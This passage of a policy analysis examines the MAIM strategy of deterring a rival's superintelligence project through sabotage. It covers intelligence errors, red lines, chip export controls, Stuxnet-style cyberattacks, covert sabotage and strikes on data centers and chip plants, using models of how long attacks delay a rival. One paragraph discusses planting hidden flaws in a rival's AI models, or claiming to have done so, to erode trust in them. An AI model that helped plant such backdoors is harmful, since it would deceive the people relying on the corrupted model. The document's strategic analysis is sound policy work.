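Arnold warns that a state could attack a harmless project (a false positive) or miss a dangerous one (a false negative). If China stockpiled advanced chips for a national cloud computing service, the United States might wrongly conclude that China was racing toward superintelligence. A state might also miss a dangerous project because its spies fail to notice a powerful new model design.

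The United States and China approach AI differently, which makes the first error easier to make. The Federation of American Scientists' *January 2026 AGI Global Risk* (2026) contrasts American companies' emphasis on breakthroughs with China's "AI Plus" strategy, which focuses more on spreading AI through existing industries. If American officials assumed that China shared Silicon Valley's goals, they could see computing power meant for factories and hospitals and wrongly conclude that China was trying to build AGI.

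An indicator can also be fairly accurate and still produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a government watches 2,000 projects, 100 of which are close to superintelligence, and that a sudden rise in chip purchases flags 80 percent of those 100 and 10 percent of the rest. The indicator then flags 80 projects that are close and 190 that are not, so only about 30 percent of the 270 flagged projects are close.

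The table shows variations of the example. In the bottom row, the government acts only if two indicators, each as accurate as the first, both flag a project.

| Share truly close | Indicators required | Close and flagged | Close but missed | Harmless but flagged | Chance that a flagged project is close |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | One | 80 | 20 | 190 | 30% |
| 1% | One | 16 | 4 | 198 | 7% |
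| 20% | One | 320 | 80 | 160 | 67% |
| 5% | Two | 64 | 36 | 19 | 77% |

The real number of leading projects is far smaller, and nobody knows the true percentages. That matters because the answer depends heavily on what officials believed before the warning. After the same warning, an official who started at 1 percent could put the danger at 7 percent, while a colleague who started at 20 percent could put it at 67 percent.

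Requiring two indicators greatly reduces false alarms but misses more of the dangerous projects. The reduction is this large only if the indicators' errors are independent. Chip purchases and electricity use would both rise if China built a harmless cloud service, so the second indicator might add almost nothing to the first.

A 30 percent chance that a project is dangerous could be enough to prompt an attack. Leaving aside the chance that the attack fails, leaders would prefer to attack if they thought missing a dangerous project was more than about 2.4 times as bad as attacking a harmless one. If they thought it was more than 19 times as bad, the original 5 percent estimate would be enough, before any warning appeared. Arnold argues that leaders may see a missed breakthrough as a threat to their state's existence, in which case better indicators would do little to restrain them.

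He also describes how each side's fear could increase the other's. If a state expects its rival to attack once the state seems close to superintelligence, it has a reason to attack first. It might do so even if its own project were harmless, because it could not count on the rival to recognize that.

The faster AI improves, the less time a government has to check how close a rival is. Arnold worries about a takeoff lasting days or less, which would be over before a government had confirmed it was happening. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that most projections allow months or years between fully automated AI research and superintelligence. IAPS points out that if progress is too fast, China may not notice in time, but if it is too slow, the United States may never gain a decisive lead. An attack would therefore be both useful and possible only if the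 pace of progress fell between these extremes.

Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that poor visibility is a danger of any race to superintelligence rather than a defect specific to MAIM. They are right about the source of the danger, but a strategy of well-timed sabotage has to rely on the same poor information.

### Iraq in 2003

The United States invaded Iraq in March 2003 to remove weapons of mass destruction that Iraq did not have. The Bush administration called its policy preemption, but the war was preventive because it was aimed at a possible future threat rather than an imminent attack.

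In October 2002, American intelligence agencies judged in a joint assessment that Iraq possessed chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear program. After the invasion, the Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country for the weapons, reported that the nuclear program had ended in 1991. The group found no significant stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons. A presidential commission concluded in 2005 that the agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all their prewar judgments about these weapons.

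Some of the mistaken evidence concerned aluminum tubes that Iraq had tried to buy. Analysts at the Central Intelligence Agency believed the tubes were for centrifuges to enrich uranium. Specialists at the Department of Energy correctly thought they were more likely for artillery rockets. AI chips can be misread in the same way, and they have many more harmless uses than the tubes did.

The agencies had made the opposite mistake a decade earlier. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors found that Iraq's nuclear program was much more advanced than Western governments had realized. Having missed a real program, analysts became quicker to explain missing evidence as a sign of concealment. Saddam Hussein made matters worse by leaving some doubt about his weapons, partly to deter Iran. An agency embarrassed by a surprise like DeepSeek's might overcorrect much as those analysts did.

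American leaders had better information available before they invaded Iraq. United Nations inspectors had worked there for almost four months and reported no evidence of a revived nuclear program. Some historians think that American leaders wanted the war for other reasons and used the intelligence about Iraqi weapons to justify it. If so, better intelligence about a rival's AI might not prevent an attack either.

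Unlike Iraq in 2003, China can destroy American cities, so an American president would probably demand much stronger evidence before attacking it. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* says it is hard to imagine that intelligence about a rival's AI would be reliable enough to justify starting a war. Officials looking for AGI might also disagree about whether they had found it, whereas everyone in 2003 agreed on what a nuclear weapon was.

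### Testing whether officials could judge

RAND ran Two Moonshots, a game about a $200 billion Chinese AGI program, six times. Players advised a simulated national security adviser on what to recommend to the president. They had to judge whether China's timetable was plausible, and then whether an American company's claim to have reached AGI was true. How much time they thought they had depended on what they meant by AGI.

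Players wanted the government to be able to find out quickly whether being first would bring a lasting advantage. Some wanted an aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's normal procedures. That would save time, but those procedures are where a skeptical specialist might be heard. Players who worried more about the safety of AI itself were more willing to give up some of America's advantage in exchange for an understanding with China.

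RAND had run 52 sessions of about two hours each, using nine scenarios, when Rich Girven wrote about the wider series of exercises. Girven lists both the need for trustworthy technical verification and the need to act quickly, which conflict because checking a technical claim takes time. The games suggest that the US government lacks a reliable way to check claims about AGI, though they can't predict what a real president would do. CNAS recommends a system for tracking both the inputs to AGI and the performance of leading models.

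### Why there is no clear red line

A government could avoid some of these judgments by announcing in advance what would trigger an attack. MIRI argues that a red line is useful in this setting only if the rival cannot reach the dangerous result without crossing it, the other side can detect a crossing, and the line can be explained clearly.

The leading candidate for the threshold is what Hendrycks calls an intelligence recursion, in which thousands of AI systems carry out AI research without human help. MIRI objects that this comes very late. A company might already be using AI to write most of its software, and could move quickly from there to automated research and then to a decisive advantage.

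It could also be gradual. AI might begin by writing code for human researchers, then run their experiments, and later choose which experiments to run while a person approved the list. That person might approve more and more experiments without reading about them. Each step would seem too small to justify a war. Strategists call this "salami slicing". IAPS notes that a country could do the same with hardware by slowly adding chips and enlarging its training runs.

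Drawing the line at some earlier, dangerous ability creates a different problem, because AI models tend to improve at many things together. A model that is better at ordinary programming will probably also be better at AI research, so it would be hard to ban progress in AI research ability without also banning progress in programming. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Peter Wildeford lists unclear red lines and limited visibility among the reasons that AI is poorly suited to the kind of deterrence that worked with nuclear weapons.

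*Superintelligence Strategy*, the original MAIM paper, suggests that states could use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections. MIRI finds this circular because the threat has to be tied to a red line that the state can monitor, and the state needs the inspections to monitor it. A state could avoid this problem by threatening something unrelated to dangerous AI, but that would look more like blackmail.

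Hendrycks and Khoja answer that deterrence does not require a precise line. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They have not defined "sufficiently", yet no rival has used a cyberattack to take down the US power grid. Laws often rely on vague words such as "reasonable" and still influence how people behave. IAPS adds that nobody has specified exactly what a Russian aircraft must do before a NATO country shoots it down, yet Russia would probably be bolder if it knew that NATO would not respond.

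These examples show that a vague threat can work when everyone would recognize a serious violation. A blackout or a fighter jet over Poland is obvious within minutes. But a laboratory that has handed most of its research to AI may look much as it did the month before, and its own managers may disagree about whether anything important has changed. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that vagueness is useful only up to a point, and say that a threshold as empty as "AGI" would not work.

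Hendrycks and Khoja also suggest that a state can reveal its line by escalating gradually. It might begin with minor sabotage and increase the damage if the rival carried on, which would leave time to negotiate before anyone fired a missile. For this to work, the rival has to know that it was attacked, who attacked it, and which activity provoked the attack. Elsewhere in the essay, they argue that MAIM does not depend on identifying the attacker. That may be true if the aim is only to make a project fail, but a rival is unlikely to learn where the line is from an anonymous fault in a training run.

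MIRI would draw the line much earlier, at the production of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power in large data centers. Outsiders can see these far more easily than a change in a laboratory's research methods. An attack at this stage would also gain more time, but it would rest on weaker evidence that the project was dangerous. Both countries already make or buy advanced chips and build large data centers on an enormous scale, so enforcing this line would require compellence, which means forcing a country to change what it is already doing.

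## Chip denial, cyber sabotage and covert action

A government that wanted to slow a rival's AI program could begin by refusing to sell it chips, without first having to decide how close the rival was to AGI. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022.

### Export controls

Controls on chip sales mostly slow the growth of a country's computing power, because the chips it already owns keep working. American policy has also wavered. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for Nvidia's H200 chip and its equivalents.

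In November 2026 the bureau tightened the rules again. Chinese companies had been getting around them by renting Nvidia chips in other countries, especially Malaysia. Data centers abroad now need an American license to supply Chinese companies with significant computing power. Existing suppliers have until February to get a license or drop those customers, according to Mint's *A game-changing move just gave America the edge over China in AI*. The article cites an estimate that rented chips abroad provide about 24 percent of China's AI computing power.

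Ending a rival's access to rented chips can work much faster than banning sales, because the owner can simply cut the customer off. The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang is back* reports that Tencent expects its next generation of models to take longer to develop, and that Alibaba may build fewer data centers than it had planned. But if China lost the full 24 percent of its capacity and the rest doubled every year, it would be back where it started in about five months. The controls do more damage if they also prevent that growth.

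China's growth depends partly on Huawei, its leading maker of AI chips. Huawei shipped 572,000 of them in China in the first half of 2026, compared with Nvidia's 678,000, according to The Standard's *Nvidia's China AI-chip share falls as Huawei closes gap, report finds*. But Huawei's chips are weaker, and Nvidia sells far more chips in other countries. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts Huawei's output of AI computing power in 2026 at less than 4 percent of Nvidia's. That share could fall to around 1 percent by 2028 if Huawei cannot buy foreign memory chips.

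Smuggling makes up some of the difference. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought China the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million Nvidia H100 chips by the end of 2025. The middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's total AI computing power. Hindustan Times' *China’s AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips* reports that Chinese companies are also looking for ways to rent chips in the United States and Europe through local firms with no obvious link to China, and that DeepSeek has been training its next main model on Huawei chips.

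ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimated in April 2026 that China had access to about an eighth of the world's AI computing power. Yet after four years of controls, Stokes still measured the American lead in months. The controls have made AI development in China slower and more expensive but have not come close to stopping it.

Export controls on chips are unlikely to start a war. They are public, so nobody has to guess who is responsible, and a government can relax them in return for concessions. China has responded with trade measures of its own, such as its 2025 restrictions on exports of rare earths, metals that many high-technology industries need. The larger drawback may come later, because every advanced chip that China learns to make reduces what Washington can withhold.

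Chip controls are also a poor way to persuade China to stop. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) counts slowing down competitors as one of a racing country's two priorities. As long as American companies keep building as fast as they can, Beijing has good reason to see the controls as an attempt to win the race.

### A blockade of Taiwan

China does not make the best AI chips used in the United States, so it cannot withhold them. It could try to cut off the supply by blockading Taiwan. Chips are light enough to leave by air, so China would have to stop aircraft as well as ships, or prevent Taiwan from importing the fuel and materials its chip plants need.

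The effect of a blockade would be small at first and grow with time. An American company that had expected to double its stock of chips every year would have half the chips it had planned on after one year without deliveries, and a quarter after two. A blockade would be a poor response to an emergency, because American developers who were about to reach superintelligence would probably already have most of the chips they needed.

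It could even backfire, because a frightened American government might take some of the chips that companies use to serve customers and give them to the leading developer, which could then have more computing power for research than before. Work on chip plants in the United States would also get more money and become more urgent.

China might call a blockade a customs inspection, but everyone would know who had ordered it. It would also hurt China's own AI companies, since the Nvidia chips they smuggle or rent come from the same plants as its rival's. A blockade is traditionally an act of war, which makes it by far the most dangerous way to deny a rival chips.

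### Stuxnet

A cyberattack can do damage without revealing who is responsible, or even that an attack happened. The best-documented example is Stuxnet, malicious code that attacked Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. The plant used thousands of centrifuges, which spin uranium gas at high speed to concentrate the kind of uranium that reactors and bombs need.

By 2006 President George W. Bush had few good options for stopping Iran's uranium enrichment, according to a *New York Times* report reprinted in D'Ascanio's *Obama Order Sped Up Wave of Cyberattacks Against Iran* (2015). European allies disagreed about sanctions, and Bush had lost credibility over Iraq. Israel was also pressing for a strike on the enrichment plant at Natanz, according to *The technopolitics of cybersecurity* (Aanonsen, 2025). Bush wanted an alternative to both bombing and diplomacy alone.

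The United States and Israel have never admitted responsibility, so much of the story comes from officials who spoke anonymously to the *Times*. They said the planners first used code to map the plant's control computers. The two countries then developed the weapon and tested it on centrifuges that Libya had given up. The first attacks, in 2008, were small. The code changed the speed of the centrifuges until some broke, while the control room received signals that everything was normal. The attackers hoped the Iranians would blame bad parts or their own incompetence, and at first the Iranians were mystified.

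Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010), in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, used international inspectors' records to estimate the damage. They found that Iran had replaced about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010, just over a tenth of the most it had ever installed at Natanz. As many as 10 percent of these machines could fail in a normal year, so the plant lost in a few months roughly as many as it might otherwise have lost in a year. They thought Stuxnet was a reasonable explanation but could not prove it.

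The officials who spoke to the *Times* also described the loss of nearly 1,000 of the 5,000 centrifuges then spinning, but they placed it in the summer of 2010, months after the losses in the inspectors' records. The figure of 1,000 is often repeated, but this discrepancy makes it less certain.

Iran recovered quickly. The inspectors' cameras recorded workers hauling away crates of broken equipment, and then hundreds of new machines arriving, Warrick reports in *Iran Nuclear Facility Recovers From Cyberattack*. The plant's output of enriched uranium rose during the months of heaviest damage, though it remained far below the machines' theoretical capacity. Iran's stockpile of low-enriched uranium grew from 839 kilograms in 2008 to 8,271 in 2013, according to the Cato Institute.

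David Sanger, who wrote the *Times* account, told WGBH (2012) that the US government's internal estimate of the delay was 18 months to two years. But Barzashka (2013), in *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?*, called the evidence of damage circumstantial and the attack neither very effective nor well timed. She argued that it may even have helped Iran. In a passage quoted by The Daily Dot, she wrote that Iran had improved its centrifuges' performance and that the attack had made it more careful about protecting its nuclear sites.

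The two sides are partly measuring different things. Barzashka looked at what Iran went on to produce, while the official estimate compares this with what Iran would have produced without the attack. Sanger pointed out that Iran fired staff and shut down working machines while it searched for the fault, and that nobody will ever know what better centrifuges it might have built otherwise. This is fair, but it also means nobody can check the estimate, which came from the government that ran the operation. The growth of Iran's stockpile suggests a shorter delay than the official estimate.

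In the summer of 2010, the code got out of Natanz on an engineer's computer and spread around the world. President Barack Obama let the attacks continue, and the officials said that at least two more followed within weeks. But outside experts could now analyze the code, and Iran knew what to look for. Albright warned that Stuxnet had become a model for attacks on other industrial sites.

Iran also hit back. The Intercept's *NSA Claims Iran Learned from Western Cyberattacks* (2015) published a secret National Security Agency (NSA) document from April 2013. The document described repeated Iranian attacks that flooded American banks' websites with traffic, and said intelligence indicated they were retaliation for Western action against Iran's nuclear program. In August 2012, Iran had also destroyed data on tens of thousands of computers at Saudi Aramco, the Saudi state oil company. Iran's own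 oil industry had suffered a similar attack four months earlier, and the NSA concluded that Iran was learning from the attacks against it.

### What carries over to AI

Stuxnet broke machines, but someone sabotaging AI training might prefer to corrupt the calculations, and a program called Fast16 is a closer precedent for that. Schneier's *Fast16 Malware* (2026) describes it as almost certainly the work of a state, probably the United States, which used it against Iran years before Stuxnet. It secretly altered the results of software for precise calculations and physical simulations. According to The Hacker News' *Pre-Stuxnet Fast16 Malware Tampered with Nuclear Weapons Simulations*, Symantec analysts found that it targeted simulations used in designing nuclear weapons.

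Paganini's *Fast16* quotes a report by the security company SentinelOne, which dated the operation to 2005 and called it a harbinger of sabotage against very expensive computing work. Security researchers published their analysis only in 2026, so this kind of sabotage can stay out of public view for two decades. They could tell from the code what it was meant to do, but not how much time Iran lost.

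AI developers test their models constantly, so a saboteur would find it hard to delay them secretly for long. The tests would probably reveal a fault that made a model much worse, while one too small to detect might not slow the developer much. The saboteur could instead try to plant a flaw that appeared only in particular circumstances, but this would do more to make the model unreliable than to delay the next one.

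Developers also save copies of a model during training. If they discover after four months that someone corrupted the model at the end of the third month, they can return to an earlier copy and lose about a month. If they cannot tell when the corruption began, they may have to start again and lose all four months. Retraining is expensive, but it uses the same chips and methods, so the second attempt should be easier than the first.

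IAPS suggests that China might also delay the United States by planting hidden flaws in American models, or by claiming to have done so. The US government might then hesitate to trust those models with military work. A false claim would be easy to make and could take skilled people months to check. In Iran, too, some of the delay came from searching for a fault. But distrust would probably slow ordinary research less, because developers can check whether a model's ideas and code work.

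Repeating an attack is likely to be harder than carrying it out once. A victim that finds the flaw an attacker used can repair it and look for similar ones. Barnett and Scher raise the possibility that attackers could eventually run out of usable methods. If the first attack delayed a developer by three months, and better defenses made each later delay half as long as the one before, even an endless series of attacks would cause a total delay of no more than six months. If the defenses never improved, ten attacks would cause a delay of two and a half years. The real numbers are unknown, but a plan to hold back a rival for years depends on later attacks losing little of their effect.

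A developer can also disconnect its most sensitive work from the internet. This is not complete protection, since Stuxnet got into Natanz, which was not connected either. It would also be awkward for an AI company, whose researchers share code and computing power across many sites. These precautions would slow research, which would gain the attacker some time, but they would also make the developer harder to attack and spy on.

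The political scientist Lennart Maschmeyer argues that an attacker who improves the speed, intensity or control of a cyberattack usually has to give up some of the other two. According to Aanonsen, Maschmeyer concludes that cyberattacks are usually too slow, too weak or too unreliable to be of much strategic use. Stuxnet fits this description. It took years to prepare, did limited damage and eventually spread beyond its target. Jason Healey, a specialist in cyber conflict, replies that the effects of repeated attacks can add up, and that states have not yet tried to do as much damage as they could.

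AI models can now find serious flaws in widely used software, which could shorten the years of preparation that an attack like Stuxnet needed. Defenders can use the same models to find and repair flaws before anyone attacks, and they have full access to their own systems. A country that is ahead in AI may also have the best AI for defense, which would make it harder for a rival to catch up by sabotage. But some flaws may take much longer to repair than to find. Companies can update ordinary software within hours, while the equipment that runs a site's power and cooling may be old and difficult to take out of service.

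An attack on power or cooling would stop a site immediately, and the operators would notice. They would lose any work since the last saved copy but could restart once the power came back, unless the attack had also ruined equipment that was hard to replace. They might also be able to move the most important work to another site. The attack would affect everyone else using the data center, which could include hospitals, banks and the armed forces, so it might look like the start of a war.

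### Covert physical sabotage and pressure on researchers

Agents or hired criminals can do physical damage that cyberattacks cannot, but the attacker needs people inside the rival's country. Arranging this takes time, and someone may be caught and talk.

The April 2021 explosion at Natanz, Iran's uranium enrichment plant, is an example of what sabotage can achieve. It cut off the plant's power, and Iran blamed Israel. Zetter's *Sabotage at Iranian Nuclear Plant Was Likely Meant to Permanently Damage Centrifuges* reports that accounts of the damage conflicted. Albright thought the saboteurs' real target was the centrifuges, because power is easy to restore but centrifuges can break if they stop too suddenly. Within days, Iran announced that it would enrich uranium to 60 percent purity, much closer to weapons grade than any it had produced before.

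AI chips survive power failures, so saboteurs would have to damage the chips themselves, or equipment that takes a long time to replace, at enough sites to matter. A country could respond by guarding its data centers more closely, screening staff and spreading its chips among more sites. Saboteurs might be able to pass off one fire as an accident, but not several in the same month.

A state might also put pressure on the people who develop AI. The mildest forms, such as offering researchers better jobs elsewhere or refusing them visas, are hardly coercive. A state can also threaten researchers or their families or, at the extreme, kill them. Between 2010 and 2012, attackers killed at least four Iranian scientists, most of whom had links to the nuclear program. Iran blamed Israel, gave its scientists more protection and continued to enrich uranium.

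Killing researchers would probably delay AI even less. The leading companies in both countries employ thousands of people. Losing a few of the best could hurt a project that depended on knowledge they had not shared, but their colleagues would still have the code, the chips and the trained models. As AI does more of the research, the loss of any one person will matter less.

Threats might have a larger effect, because frightened researchers may leave the field or move to secret government laboratories, where they would be safer and outsiders would know less about their work. Neither government could easily ignore the murder of its citizens at home, even if it had been willing to overlook the theft or corruption of their files. IAPS nevertheless ranks assassinations as less severe than missile strikes. That may be right if severity means physical destruction, but the public may demand revenge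 more loudly for the death of a known scientist with a family than for the destruction of an empty data center.

### Would the target retaliate?

Stokes's view that cyberattacks might not bring large-scale retaliation has some support. IAPS agrees that states have come to treat cyberattacks as normal, unlike missile strikes. Healey and the political scientist Robert Jervis go further and argue that in some circumstances a cyberattack can release pressure by letting a government respond to a rival without using armed force. Aanonsen warns that scholars built much of this thinking on Stuxnet, which is a narrow basis for a general rule.

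Iran's behavior partly supports Stokes. The Council on Foreign Relations describes Iran's attacks on American banks as unsophisticated, and Iran did not fire missiles at the United States in response to Stuxnet. But Iran was much weaker than its attackers and had good reason to fear a war with them. Lindsay concludes from the case that cyber options are most attractive when deterrence is intact. This suggests that fear of a larger war kept the conflict limited, so Iran's restraint does not show that states regard sabotage as harmless.

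China and the United States could do each other far more damage than Iran could do to either. In 2024 American agencies warned that Chinese hackers had gained access to the networks of critical US infrastructure and could disrupt it during a crisis. If American sabotage delayed a Chinese AI project by a year, Beijing could retaliate with sabotage of its own against targets much more important than bank websites.

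The stakes would also be higher. Healey suggests that governments may take greater risks in cyberspace if they fear for their survival. A government would probably sabotage a rival's AI on a large scale only if it thought losing the race could be disastrous, and the rival might think the same about being stopped. IAPS adds that because AI infrastructure is so closely tied to economic and military power, an attack on it could seem more aggressive than the attacker intended.

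A single intrusion that ruined a few weeks of training might go undiscovered. If the victim did discover it, the result would probably be accusations, sanctions and a cyberattack in return. Repeated attacks are easier to recognize as a campaign, and each one adds to the pressure on leaders to respond. An attack that killed people or caused a long blackout would be more dangerous, since American generals have hinted at a nuclear response to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack. Stokes's claim is therefore more convincing for small attacks that gain little time than for sabotage that could hold back a determined rival for a year or more.

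## Bombing data centers and chip plants

A missile can destroy AI chips that would survive a power failure. On March 1, 2026, Iranian drones hit data centers run by Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. The Uptime Institute judged this the first confirmed military attack on one of the giant cloud companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE*.

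### The Gulf strikes

After American and Israeli strikes on its territory, Iran retaliated by attacking Gulf states that host American forces. Its drones hit two Amazon data centers in the UAE, and another drone came down near one in Bahrain. The strikes damaged buildings and disrupted power, and water used to fight the fires caused further damage in some places, according to an Amazon statement quoted in Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* (2026). *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE* reports that the outages disrupted banking, payments, ride sharing, food delivery and business software.

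Amazon divides each of its cloud regions into several availability zones, each made up of one or more data centers, so that another zone can take over if one has a fire or a power failure. Accidents rarely disable two separate sites on the same day, but an attacker can do so deliberately. TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* reports that Iran knocked out two of Amazon's three zones in the UAE at once, which defeated the standard recovery plans.

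From the start, Amazon expected a long recovery (Bloomberg Government, *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain*, 2026). In April a second zone in Bahrain failed, which took the whole region offline. In July Iran claimed that cruise missiles had destroyed Amazon's infrastructure in Bahrain, but nobody had independently confirmed this (Altawell, *Iran's IRGC claims missile strike on Amazon data infrastructure in Bahrain*, 2026). In mid-September Amazon told customers that it could not recover anything they had stored only in Bahrain or in one of the UAE zones. It is replacing equipment in the UAE but has given no completion date, and its next update on Bahrain will come in early 2027 (Khaleej Times, *Amazon AWS unable to restore access to Bahrain*, 2026).

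Iran also threatened sites other than Amazon's. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #71* cites a WIRED report that Iran had threatened American AI data centers in the Middle East because of AI's use in military targeting. In April, Iran's armed forces released a video that identified one of them, Stargate UAE, a $30 billion AI complex under construction in Abu Dhabi. The video included a map, and The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* reports that two people confirmed the location, which was not public and is near an air base with American troops.

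A few drones were enough to put large commercial data centers out of service for more than six months. Stopping a country's AI development is a much bigger task. Amazon's Gulf sites served banks, delivery companies and other businesses, while most of the leading AI models are built in the United States, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Even the effect on military AI is unclear, because the US military runs an unclassified version of Anthropic's Claude on Amazon's cloud but has not disclosed whether the strikes affected its operations.

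Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to quit Middle East data centers* reports that most of Amazon's customers restored backups or copied their data to other regions. An AI developer with copies of its models elsewhere would still need spare chips, and tens of thousands of advanced ones would be much harder to find at short notice than storage for a bank's records.

The repair time is also a poor guide to how quickly a great power could rebuild. Amazon was working in a region still under attack, and it could keep many of its customers by moving them. A government that thought its survival depended on AI would probably spend more and accept more danger.

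### A model of larger attacks

A quantitative model from 2026 estimates how much an attacker would have to destroy to cause a serious delay. It projects when each country would have the means to train a target AI, which is either one better than the best human AI researchers or a superintelligence. It then subtracts the computing power that an attack would destroy and repeats the projection. The delay is the difference between the two dates.

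A country can reach the target by adding chips or by improving its software. If a new method trains an equally good model with half the computation, the same chips can do twice as much useful work. "Effective compute" combines the two by adjusting the amount of computing power for how efficiently the software uses it.

The projected growth in chips comes from a forecast by the researcher Romeo Dean, and the estimates of how each country's chips are divided among sites come from Epoch AI's data. China starts with about 14 percent of the world's AI computing power. The author reduces this to 9 percent by the time of the attack, assuming that Washington will have partly cut off imports, smuggling and rentals. The forecast of software progress comes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and it assumes that more chips also speed up software research because researchers can run more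 experiments and use more AI assistants.

The author tests three levels of attack, the lowest of which has two versions.

| Attack | What the attacker destroys | Effect in the model |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal, on data centers | 50 to 90 percent of the computing power in use | Very little delay |
| Minimal, on chip plants | The leading plants that make and package AI chips | A maximum delay nearly ten times as long, but only if the attack comes early |
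| Medium | Data centers and chip plants together | A similar maximum, but later attacks remain useful |
| Maximal | The same, followed by 90 percent of new computing power every month | The longest delays |

The author estimates that large attacks would gain roughly one to five years. An attack in the last year before superintelligence would gain at most three, even if the attacker kept bombing. These results support one of Wildeford's objections to MAIM, that sabotage might not be effective enough to deter.

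A maximal attack would also mean a continuing air war. The attacker would have to find and bomb new data centers as they opened, month after month, with no natural point at which to stop and negotiate.

### Why destroyed computing power comes back

Even destroying 90 percent of a rival's data centers has a weak effect, because a fast-growing country has yet to build most of its future computing power.

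Suppose a country has 100 units of computing power and plans to double it every year. An attacker destroys 90 units, but building continues on schedule. Over the next year the country adds the planned 100 units and ends with 110, more than it had before the attack. After two years it has 310 units instead of 400, and after three years 710 instead of 800. It remains 90 units short of its plan, but the shortfall becomes a smaller and smaller share of the total.

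The table shows how much later the country reaches each level. The last column gives the delay if the attack also halves the country's planned rate of building.

| Computing power | When the country would have it without an attack | Delay if building stays on schedule | Delay if building falls to half the planned rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Today | 11 months | 18 months |
| 200 | In 1 year | 6 months | 15 months |
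| 400 | In 2 years | 4 months | 14 months |
| 800 | In 3 years | 2 months | 13 months |

These invented figures leave out software, but they show that an attacker has to slow the country's building program, which does more lasting harm than destroying almost everything the country already has. If the country keeps building on schedule, the delay shrinks toward nothing. If it builds at half the planned rate, the delay settles at about a year, because the country stays one doubling behind.

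The same growth limits what an attacker could gain by frightening a developer into a pause. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), which models AI development under different degrees of restraint, points out that installed computing power keeps growing while a laboratory slows down or stops. The laboratory therefore reaches each later stage with more chips than it would otherwise have had. A halt that stopped research but not construction would allow a faster restart.

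### Chip plants and the problem of timing

Destroying chip plants would limit future growth in AI computing power. At most about ten plants make or package the most advanced AI chips, and the model's author thinks losing them would probably prevent more than 90 percent of new AI computing power for years. Building a chip plant typically takes three to five years, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. *America's Superintelligence Project* also predicts that moving the supply chain to the United States would take years.

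The closer a country is to superintelligence, the less an attack on its chip plants delays it. Suppose a country's stock of chips and the efficiency of its software both double every year, so its effective compute quadruples. If an attacker stops the supply of new chips, only software can still improve, and the country needs twice as long to cover the remaining distance. An attack two years before superintelligence then causes a two-year delay, as long as the plants stay closed. An attack three months before causes only a three-month delay, because the developer already has nearly all the chips it needs.

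Bombing a chip plant works best early, when the attacker has the least evidence that it is necessary. Two years before a breakthrough, the rival might be making only ordinary commercial progress, and nobody could be sure the breakthrough was two years away. Leaders would have to risk a major war based on a forecast. Three months before the breakthrough, the evidence would be better, but the attack would gain little.

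A red line at automated AI research makes this worse, because a rival would cross it so late. Escalating gradually causes a similar problem, though MIRI notes that starting with milder sabotage can show whether stronger measures are necessary. In the simple example, a government that spent the first of its two years on sanctions and cyberattacks would halve the delay it could gain by bombing the plants afterward.

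The strongest argument for the medium attack is that an attacker could avoid the dilemma by hitting data centers and chip plants together. Destroying most of the existing chips would make the defender depend on new ones again, so losing the plants would still matter at a late stage. This requires a much larger attack, which would probably include targets on the rival's home soil.

### Would the defender keep building?

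The model's most important assumption is that the defender keeps building as fast as planned. The author acknowledges that investors and insurers might refuse to pay for new data centers after an attack, and says the results apply to a government willing to cover the cost itself.

The Gulf provides some evidence on both sides. The UAE is going ahead with the first phase of its AI campus, although Iran has publicly threatened it. But OpenAI, which was expected to use a fifth of the campus's eventual capacity, had not signed a lease in September, more than a year after the announcement. Tom's Hardware attributes the information about the lease to a *Wall Street Journal* report, which does not establish how much of the hesitation was due to the war.

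Construction often runs late even in peacetime. Oxford Smith School's *35-50% of planned AI data centres are behind schedule* (2026) warns that some announced projects may be completed years late or not at all. This makes the model's growth forecasts look optimistic, but it does not necessarily make bombing more effective. The effect of an attack depends on how much it slows construction beyond the delays that would have happened anyway.

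Electricity is likely to be the main difficulty in rebuilding a bombed data center. Phillips-Robins and colleagues found in a financial model for the Carnegie Endowment (2026) that the time it takes to get power affects a data center's returns more than energy prices or tax breaks. If an attack destroyed the chips but left the power lines and substations intact, the country could rebuild on the same site without waiting for a new connection. A careful attacker would therefore hit the electrical equipment too. As IAPS notes, the argument for MAIM already includes strikes on the energy infrastructure that training depends on. But such equipment may also supply homes and hospitals.

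The model may underestimate the effect of attacking data centers, because companies often expand them in stages. An attack on a growing site, such as Google's in Nebraska, would destroy the chips there and also delay the installation of later ones. Those chips might leave the factory on time but sit in a warehouse because the building meant for them had burned down. The result would lie between the last two columns of the table.

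The assumption about software matters almost as much. If an attacker destroyed 90 percent of a country's chips and kept it from getting more, software would have to become ten times as efficient to make up the loss. That would take about three years and four months if efficiency doubled every year, but only about ten months if AI had sped up research so much that efficiency doubled every three months.

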